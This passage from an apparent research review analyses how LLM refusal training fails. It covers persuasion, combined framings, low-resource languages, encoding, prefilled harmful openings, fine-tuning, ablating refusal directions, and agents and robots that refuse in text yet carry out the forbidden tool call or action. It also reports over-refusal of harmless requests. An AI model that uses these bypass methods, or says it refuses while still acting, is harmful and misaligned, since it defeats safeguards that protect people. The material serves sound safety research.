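Compliance rose for every principle in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. But the table is not a reliable ranking of the principles, because a different prompt based on the same principle might have worked better or worse. The control for commitment is a weak match for the persuasive version, since in the published example the control contains no earlier exchange, while the persuasive version includes a full answer on a related subject. Excluding commitment, the average increase is about 12 points.

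The same models' compliance with the same requests ranged from 19% to 57% across the seven controls. The neutral setting around a request therefore changed the result by up to 38 percentage points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. A study that compared each persuasive prompt with a bare request would have mixed the effect of the setting with that of persuasion.

The compliance rates are of little use for estimating how often the models comply with forbidden requests in general. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, since persuasion can't raise a rate of 100% and might not move a rate of zero. In an earlier study of GPT-4o mini, persuasion had raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models' reasoning may explain the smaller effect, but the earlier study also used an easier request, which was to insult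 the user.

External filters could have distorted a test like this. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), another study of persuasion, sent 7,664 prompts to six commercial models and recorded where each refusal came from. An input filter produced about half of Claude Opus 5's refusals, and 517 of the filter's 794 blocks were of prompts that outside sources had labelled harmless. The filters blocked no inputs to Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. The Pennsylvania results for those two models therefore probably reflect the models' own refusals, although the two studies used different prompts.

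### Several framings at once

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tested combined framings on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with published weights, using 70 prompts in seven harm categories. One framing alone had a success rate of 14.3%, and the best combinations reached 71.4%.

These percentages exactly match the paper's list of one and five successful categories out of seven. The rates may therefore count categories rather than individual replies, and if so, the whole increase is four categories. The paper reports a separate result for only one of the three framings and has no harmless control.

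The paper argues that combinations of framings succeed because they lie further from the training data. If so, adding a third framing should have helped, but a pair of framings did as well as all three. The paper also proposes that several harmless tasks at once leave the model with too little capacity for safety reasoning. The experiment did not measure this effect, which is closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalisation.

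### Languages with little training text

Translating a request preserves its meaning but can make it unlike most of the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that refusal carries over between languages more easily than between tenses, because a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages. Later results support this only for languages with plenty of text online.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. Ten high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, each made up more than 1% of the collection, and six low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Khmer, each made up less than 0.1%. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless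 requests for each language.

The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so they still treated harmful and harmless requests differently there, though much less than in English. Aziz and colleagues also found internal signs that the models still detected the harm in many requests they failed to refuse.

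The judge in this study looked for refusals, but a small model writing in Khmer may fail to refuse without giving a useful answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked replies to harmful requests for both refusal and usefulness in ten models and seven languages. When models with weak language skills gave few harmful replies, it was partly because they refused and partly because they could not understand or answer in the language. The models also differed widely. When they replied without using a software tool, Gemma 4 31B gave harmful answers up to 24.5% of the time, most often in Igbo, while Qwen 3.5 27B gave none.

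Translated requests can sound unnatural, which might itself affect refusals. *LSR* (2026) instead used requests written in four West African languages, phrased as a native speaker might phrase them. Refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in these languages, so awkward translation is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

### Encoded text and the harmless control

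Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 encoded questions about getting into a cinema without paying, and also refuses 99 of 100 encoded questions about the cinema's opening hours. It is reacting to the code, so its refusals are no evidence that it recognised anything harmful.

Most tests of encoded prompts send only harmful requests and so cannot detect this. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, added the missing half. They used the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and calculated a harm gap:

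$$
\text{harm gap} = \text{refusal rate}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{refusal rate}_{\text{harmless}}
$$

The harm gap is 100 points for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing. The table compares plain requests with versions that replace some letters with similar-looking characters.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: harm gap |
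|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

The models refused 91% to 99% of encoded harmful requests and 30% to 99% of encoded harmless ones, depending on the model. The usual test, which uses only harmful requests, can therefore be misleading because it makes the models look almost equally safe. Mistral refused harmful requests more than twice as often when they were encoded, but it distinguished them from harmless requests less well than before.

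The encoded prompts also included a statement that the text was encoded. To test this statement separately from the changed characters, Zhang and colleagues added it before plain text. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen's hardly changed, at 11% and 12%, so Qwen's worse results on encoded prompts came from the altered characters.

Results for one encoding don't carry over to others. Under a second encoding, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. Qwen's refusal rate was 77 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, a gap almost as large as for plain text. Mistral could not read this encoding, and the judge recorded all of its responses as refusals, whether the request was harmful or harmless.

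Mistral's result shows why failing to read an input is different from being safe. As instructed, the judge counted irrelevant replies and replies that only repeated the prompt as refusals, and a model that can't decode a message will produce many of these. The protection disappears if a later version learns to read the code, as happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiment. All four models could usually recover text written in the similar-looking characters, and leaving out replies that only repeated the prompt changed the harm gaps with these characters by less than their margins of error.

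Zhang and colleagues could track how the harm gap (the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones) developed in Tülu 3 because copies of the model from each stage of training are public. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the gap grew from 55 to 80 points on plain text and from 20 to 46 on encoded text. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. The later training therefore carried over to encoded text, but the gap there remained about 35 points smaller than on plain text. A test with only harmful requests would not have shown this progress, since refusals of those went from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance.

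The tests used small models and 100 requests per condition, so the rates may not apply to commercial products. Tests of commercial products still need a control with harmless requests, particularly where a filter may block whatever looks unusual.

### Software tools and robots

Models increasingly act through software tools that can search databases, send messages or change records. To use one, the model writes a command called a tool call. Another program carries out this command even if the model refuses the request in its written reply.

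*Mind the GAP* (2026) found that models sometimes refuse in text while making the forbidden tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls it recorded came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A test that checked only the text would have scored those cases as safe. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, concluded that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, models went ahead with 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

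*Before Retrieval Begins* also trained models on written refusals without tool calls. Harmful tool use fell in three combinations of model and training method, with no loss of the harmless behaviour tested, though each of these results came from a single training run. The same method gave no clear benefit in other models, so text refusals can carry over to actions, but not reliably.

Controlling a robot is even further from chat. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water. They gave each model the same tasks in several settings, first in text and then in control of a simulated two-armed robot.

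| Setting | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| A user asks for written instructions | 73% |
| The model, told that it controls a robot, writes a plan | 84% |
| The model writes code for the robot | 25% |
| The model moves the grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| The model moves the joints, using camera images | 19% |

The written plan serves as a control. Telling a model that it controlled a robot made refusals more common, so the idea of a robot did not cause the drop in refusals. Missing information about the objects did not cause it either. When the models wrote plans with the objects named, they refused the task involving the can in 51 of 70 attempts and the one involving the power bank in 68 of 70. When they moved the grippers with the same list of objects, they never refused either task.

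Tests on a physical robot gave similar results. Six models that moved the grippers refused 18% of 612 trials. Three models that moved the joints refused 41% of 252, somewhat more than in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its physical trials.

The transcripts suggest several causes. Most often, the model misidentified an object and so missed the hazard, which is a failure of vision more than of refusal. In other trials it identified the object correctly but did not account for the consequences. In 174 trials where a model agreed to put the can on the burner, no transcript mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models warn of these dangers in text.

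GPT-5.6 Sol gave the clearest examples of a model recognising a problem and failing to act on it. In three attempts at a task that involved stabbing a doll, it identified the doll and went ahead, although it had refused the same act in every text sample. This behaviour is clearly inconsistent, but it is a weak example of harm, because stabbing a doll injures nobody and both Claude models agreed to every user's written request for help with it.

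Each task had only one wording, and all five tasks were unsafe. Adding safe tasks would show whether the remaining refusals were caused by the danger or by doubt about what the camera showed. Unlike a jailbreak test, the study used mostly ordinary-sounding instructions that a user might give without realising the danger.

### Missing coverage or competing objectives?

The past-tense and language studies are the best evidence that refusal training misses some inputs. Changing a request's tense or language doesn't add an instruction that could compete with safety. Training on a small number of past-tense refusals removed most of the past-tense failures on requests outside the training set. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 3% to 6%, so general caution can't explain an improvement that large. In the language study, models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less available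 text, but they still answered harmless ones. The training data for these models is not public, so missing coverage remains an inference in both cases.

Paraphrases also add no competing instruction, and their low average success rate suggests that refusal training covers most rewordings but misses scattered ones. The related questions are harder to classify because they could contain parts of an answer, which may have made it more natural for the model to continue.

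Persuasion is the clearest case of pressure from another objective, because the controls kept the request and most of its context the same. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text how people respond to social cues, and that human feedback then rewards cooperative replies. Some appeals also change what a model can reasonably infer. A respected expert is more likely to have a legitimate reason for asking, so a model that answers may have judged the request differently rather than given in to pressure. Praise and time pressure provide no such reason, so the smaller increases in compliance they produced, 7 and 9 points, are better estimates of the effect of pressure alone.

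The study of combined framings can't separate the two explanations, because each combination was both unusual and demanding. The encoded-text results don't fit either explanation well. Those models refused too much, apparently because they had learned to associate unusual formats with refusal.

It is also unclear why refusal training fails in tool use and robot control. Developers do most safety training in chat, which suggests that the training doesn't adequately cover these settings. However, pressure to finish a task may also make an agent less likely to refuse, and some of the robot failures came from poor vision or reasoning. Researchers could follow the design of the persuasion study and give a robot the same instruction with and without pressure to complete it. If the model refused equally rarely in both conditions, that pressure would be an unlikely cause.

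## Does refusal training change only the start of an answer?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, a problem they called shallow safety alignment. Part of their evidence came from Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta with no refusal training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The competing objectives explanation depends on a model seldom stopping once it has begun to answer a forbidden request, and shallow safety alignment would explain why that happens. The models they tested are now old, but later studies have found related weaknesses in some models that reason before answering.

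### A refusal opening as a shortcut

Qi and colleagues gave two base models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and started the models' answers with one of five refusal openings. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Depending on the opening, the share of harmful answers fell to between 2% and 16% for Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Google's Gemma-7B. The chat versions, which have had refusal training, gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests, respectively, without a supplied opening.

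A base model can do this because in ordinary text an apology and a "cannot" usually lead to an explanation rather than to what was refused. Training therefore only needs to make the opening more likely, since the model can already continue the refusal from there. The chat models did begin with nearly fixed phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

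The difficult part of refusing is recognising which requests to refuse, and a forced opening skips it. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports that the newer Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 99.0% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when every answer started with a refusal. However, its refusal rate on harmless requests in another set rose from 10% to 29%.

### Measuring the change word by word

Qi and colleagues then looked for the shortcut in the chat models. They took a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests and gave it to a base model and its chat version one token at a time (a token is a word or piece of a word). At each position k, they calculated the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' predictions are:

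$$
D_k = \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)
$$

Here x is the request and y_{<k} is the part of the harmful answer before position k. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so refusal training had changed the start of the answer more than the rest. After several words of a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next word much as the base model did.

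Such a model can look very safe. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of starting one multiplied by the probability of carrying on:

$$
P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{start}) \times P(\text{carry on} \mid \text{start})
$$

Suppose a base model starts to comply with half of harmful requests and, once it has started, continues 80% of the time, so it gives a harmful answer to 40% of them. Training that cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% without changing the chance of continuing lowers the total to 0.08%. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it still continues 80% of the time.

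When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%. Several kinds of attack exploit this weakness.

The first few tokens also matter when a company trains a chat model further for a particular job. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, using no harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions of the first five tokens and a weak penalty for later ones, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Without the penalty, the rate for Gemma's chat model rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so some models' refusals are less fragile than others'.

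Refusal training can have some effect beyond the start of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction under the baseline method was 3.3 on a logarithmic scale, which makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely. Introducing the training examples in stages raised the reduction to 9.0. Refusal training is therefore "shallow" in the sense that most of the change happens near the start of an answer, and a different training method can shift the change further into the answer.

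### Why the change stays near the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to both main stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write the example replies rarely start giving harmful instructions and then stop, so the examples show how to open with a refusal but not how to refuse partway through an answer.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. If the model already opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, the reward model has almost no harmful continuations to penalize.

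In principle, the reinforcement learning objective favours turning back to a refusal after a harmful opening. In the earlier illustration, ideal training multiplied the odds of refusing by about 1,097. The same factor applies partway through an answer, as long as a late refusal earns the same reward as an early one. If a reference model would turn back from a harmful opening 1% of the time, the ideal model would turn back 92% of the time. But a real model has to produce some harmful openings in training to learn what should follow them. If only one reply in 10,000 starts that way, the model gets almost no practice at turning back.

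Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason why refusal training would mainly affect the start of an answer. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong, and a base model already predicts the later words of a refusal fairly well. They prove that later words provide only a weak training signal in supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation if the base model is nearly certain of them.

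Measurements by Lyu and colleagues support a milder version of this claim. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. They point out that 0.5 is high for one exact word, because many different words could continue a refusal equally well. If so, the model still learns something from the later part of a refusal, but mostly about wording rather than whether to refuse.

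### Training models to recover from a bad start

Developers can create the missing examples artificially. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came immediately, and in the rest it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They trained the model to produce only the refusal, not the harmful text before it. They also included harmless instructions, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

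Applying this training to Llama-2-7B-Chat increased its divergence from the base model at later positions, as intended. The table gives the attack success rates on the 330 requests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 tokens of harmful text | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begins with 40 tokens of harmful text | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised text in the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
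| Varied settings for the random choice of words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two tests closely resemble the training, so the large improvements on them are unsurprising. The other two are better evidence that a deeper change helps in general, although machine-optimised prompts still worked on almost a fifth of the requests. Further training on harmful examples could still remove the refusals.

The model's general usefulness fell only slightly. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%. Those comparisons use ordinary instructions, however, so they are a weak test of over-refusal. Qi and colleagues also had to add their examples to a finished chat model, because Meta had not published its training process. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work as part of the original training.

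Lyu and colleagues argue that extending refusal training deeper into an answer is not enough, because a model tends to continue the preceding text at any point in the answer. They recommend training the model to recover from harmful text wherever it appears. Models may already have much of what this requires, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal assessment of harm persists through a long answer.

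### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, so the opening of the answer is no longer the first thing it generates. The model could use the extra text to consider whether to refuse. But the opening of the reasoning might take over the role the opening of the answer had.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful and borderline requests to four open models. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so the reasoning affected at least some of the outcomes.

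For some requests, whether the model refused depended heavily on its chain of thought. In a small DeepSeek model trained to imitate a larger one, the first sentence of that reasoning often determined the outcome for these requests. In one case, one opening sentence led to a refusal in all 15 attempts, while another with nearly the same meaning led to almost full compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was usually determined more gradually. That training may explain the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways.

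Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found less sign of deliberation in four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B. Using a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, they could predict whether it would refuse with 76% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they kept only the first fifth of a chain of thought and generated eight answers from it, the answers seldom disagreed about whether to refuse.

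The text was often misleading. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most of these switches (71% to 92%, depending on the model) had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

Many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so an early, predictable outcome isn't necessarily a fault. Turning the reasoning off is a more informative test. Ri and colleagues found that 70% to 97% of requests had the same usual outcome with reasoning on or off. Reasoning made three of the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B less willing to answer either, so no model improved on both kinds.

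The two studies conflict less than they seem. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked closely at requests whose outcome varied, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all their requests. Reasoning could decide some close cases and make little difference to the other requests.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) also found that refusals depend little on reasoning ability. Disabling the neurons most important for reasoning badly damaged a model's reasoning but barely affected its refusals. However, the safety task was much easier than the reasoning task, which might be why performance on it barely changed.

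In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) set the first word of the reasoning to one about safety in two small DeepSeek reasoning models. This cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the other. A single artificial token trained for the same purpose reduced the rates to 2.2% and 4.8%. When the researchers trained such a token for the start of the user's request instead, the rates were 41.9% and 64.9%, so the token's position made a large difference.

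The artificial token also raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused, from 5.2% to 11.6% in the first model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the second. Adversarial framings still succeeded about a quarter of the time against the first model. Yang and colleagues suggest that these framings affect how the model assesses the request before it starts to write, in which case a better opening would come too late to help.

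The critical point can come after the opening. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* that, in some poorly aligned models, internal signs of refusal lasted through the reasoning and dropped just before the answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that reasoning helped GPT-OSS models resist a harmful start to their output, but several Qwen3 models did worse with reasoning on.

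### Recovery training for reasoning models

Qi and colleagues' method can also work on a chain of thought. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first shows that small DeepSeek models tend to follow whatever reasoning they start from. When four models had to continue from the reasoning of a less safe model, their average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%.

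The researchers then used such flawed starts in reinforcement learning. They paired some harmful requests with the beginning of unsafe reasoning, and some harmless requests with the beginning of overcautious reasoning. The reward depended only on the final answer, so to earn a high score the model had to abandon the reasoning it had been given. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests, for a model with 8 billion weights.

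| Measure | Original model | Ordinary training | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers, unsafe start to the reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers, adversarial framings | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful answers, harmless requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

After ordinary training, the model refused almost all plain harmful requests, but its refusals still depended on its reasoning starting well. Ordinary training also increased over-refusal, while recovery training did not. Neither method increased over-refusal on the same test in a larger model with 14 billion weights, so recovery training may not have this advantage in every model.

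The content of the supplied reasoning mattered. When Peng and colleagues started the model off with safe reasoning, it did worse than with no supplied reasoning, probably because it could earn the reward without correcting anything. The model also did worse when they supplied unsafe reasoning for every harmful request rather than for half of them, because it got no practice at starting safely by itself.

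Ri and colleagues tested nine other defences and found that most either failed to help or reduced harmful answers only by making the model refuse more harmless requests. Several of these defences train a model on examples of good safety reasoning. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such examples teach a model to continue good reasoning but not to correct bad reasoning.

### An explicit decision at the start

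Recovery training extends the effect of refusal training further into a response. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the intervention near the start, but replaces the refusal opening with a line assessing the user's intent, followed by a decision to comply or refuse. The model writes both before its reply at every turn of a conversation.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this way, using harmful and harmless multi-turn conversations. In the simpler version, the reward depends on whether the final decision matches the conversation's known type and whether a reply follows. It needs no model to judge the reply. The table shows the results for this version.

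| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five tests | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies, attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Instructing the models to use the new format, without training them, raised the average safe rate to 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen. More than half of Qwen's improvement therefore came from the instructions. Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, one of the two tests of over-refusal, although Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest.

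The researchers tested whether the decision controls the reply by replacing the decision in 104 harmful conversations. When they set it to "refuse", even the untrained models replied safely every time. When they set it to "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models were still much safer than the untrained ones. Training had therefore changed how the models wrote their replies as well as which decision they made.

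The decision part of the format mattered more for safety than the assessment. Without the decision line, the trained Llama model did worse than the original model against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the KL measurement and report that the effect of training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. But they measured it on ordinary replies from the original model, which contain no assessment or decision, so these labels refer only to the positions where the trained model would normally write those lines. The experiments that changed or removed the decision are better evidence of how the method works.

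The method still gives limited protection after the model has made its decision. When the researchers followed a "refuse" decision with the beginning of a harmful reply, the trained Llama model became gradually less safe as they added more text. The trained Qwen model did little better than the untrained one once the harmful text was long enough. Ma and colleagues designed the method for attackers who control only the user's messages and therefore couldn't insert text into the model's reply. Their attacks also followed fixed scripts, so it is unclear how well the method would work against people who change their approach after each refusal, as GAO's investigators did.

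## What happens inside a model when a refusal fails?

A model can answer a harmful request even when its internal activity contains a clear signal that the request is harmful. Researchers have found this in open models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. They have also found failures in which that signal is weak.

### Directions in a model's activations

When a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of the numbers, and movement along it may correlate with a property of the text, such as its language or whether it contains a harmful request.

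The usual way to find a direction is to give the model a set H of harmful requests and a set S of harmless ones. Researchers record the activations h(x) for each request x at the same layer and token position, then subtract one average from the other:

$$
r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)
$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction r is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), so only the first activation separates the groups. A new request with activations (2.8, 0.4) is close to the harmful average along this direction.

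Reading a direction in this way shows only that it correlates with harm. To test whether it affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. They compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Is there a single refusal direction?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to calculate a direction that represented the difference. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One Google model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The models also refused far fewer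 harmful requests when the researchers removed the direction, so they concluded that it governed refusal.

Later studies found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) identified several independent directions that affect refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, professional advice and questions too vague to answer. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles.

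Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models refused, for example whether they raised a moral objection or said they had no body. The researchers also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small core shared by the different kinds of refusal, along with many features specific to one or a few. The shared core would explain why the different directions have such similar effects on how often the models refuse.

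Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, measured how well a single direction predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Under identical conditions, a small Qwen model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Because all 70 were harmful, a direction that only separated harmful from harmless requests would be of limited use in predicting which ones the model refused. Kwon scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

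The best single direction reached about 0.73, while a probe, a simple classifier trained on all the activations, reached about 0.85. Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over several directions. The probe also outperformed the best single direction in Qwen models of other sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, but not in SmolLM2, another developer's model, which refuses less reliably.

The comparison is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it also uses a single direction. That direction is fitted to the decisions rather than calculated from averages. The probe's higher score shows that the averaged direction misses useful information, but it doesn't by itself show that the decision needs many dimensions. Kwon also tried using only the few dimensions along which the activations varied most.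 Three of them gave an AUC of 0.74, and adding more kept raising it. This suggests that the information is spread over multiple dimensions, but 70 requests are too few to measure the spread well.

The 2024 claim is therefore more accurate about how refusal can be controlled than about how it normally happens. Pushing hard along one direction can make a model refuse, but without that push, whether it refuses depends on more information than the direction contains.

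### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harm from refusal by looking at cases where a model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

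A chat model's prompt contains a few formatting tokens after the user's text. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they resembled those for other requests that the model answered. The first position therefore seemed to represent whether the request was harmful, and the second whether to refuse it. In Llama 2, the directions found at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

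They then tested the directions by steering the model along each one. They described a user's request, such as one for help making a cake, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. For harmless requests, steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

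A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' LessWrong forum post about their work, objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by producing words that the model has learned to use in refusals. If so, it pushes the model towards "No" in any case, and the "No" for the cake request isn't good evidence that the model still judged the request harmless. The refusal direction also produced "No" for a harmful request, where the correct answer was "Certainly". The test is more convincing about the harm direction, which changed the model's stated judgment.

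A model can have separate signals for harm and refusal and still refuse harmful requests consistently. Kwon tested harmful and harmless requests, with and without alarming words, using 120 in each group. The Qwen model refused every harmful request in both groups. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests with alarming words, compared with 8% of those without, although its harm signal for the alarming group was fairly low. The harmless groups came from different collections, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

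*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions to see what training adds. A probe could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the base models, and training did not consistently make this easier. But in all 18 pairs, training strengthened the components that push the model towards refusing harmful requests specifically. In the typical model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of this push in the base version and 64% in the chat version.

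In six reasoning models, the signal that a request was harmful remained readable throughout the chain of thought, but the push towards refusal stayed weak until the model began its answer. This is consistent with shallow alignment. *SafeDepth* (2026) gives examples in which a middle layer clearly registered a harmful request, but the model's refusal depended on whether it ran one later layer.

Behavioural tests show a similar gap. In *SEAM* (2026), computer-use agents, which operate software through its on-screen interface, carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks. When asked separately, they said to stop in 81% to 89% of the cases where they carried out the harmful task. Their judgment was poorer when they worked without reasoning first, and they then also said to stop for 38% to 44% of the matching harmless tasks.

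### Three patterns of failure

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals when an adversarial framing succeeded, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It calculated the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. The table summarises the results for three types of framing in Llama. Qwen showed similar patterns.

| Framing | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
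|---|---|---|---|
| The model plays a persona | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Another model repeatedly rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| The request is disguised as a coding task | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

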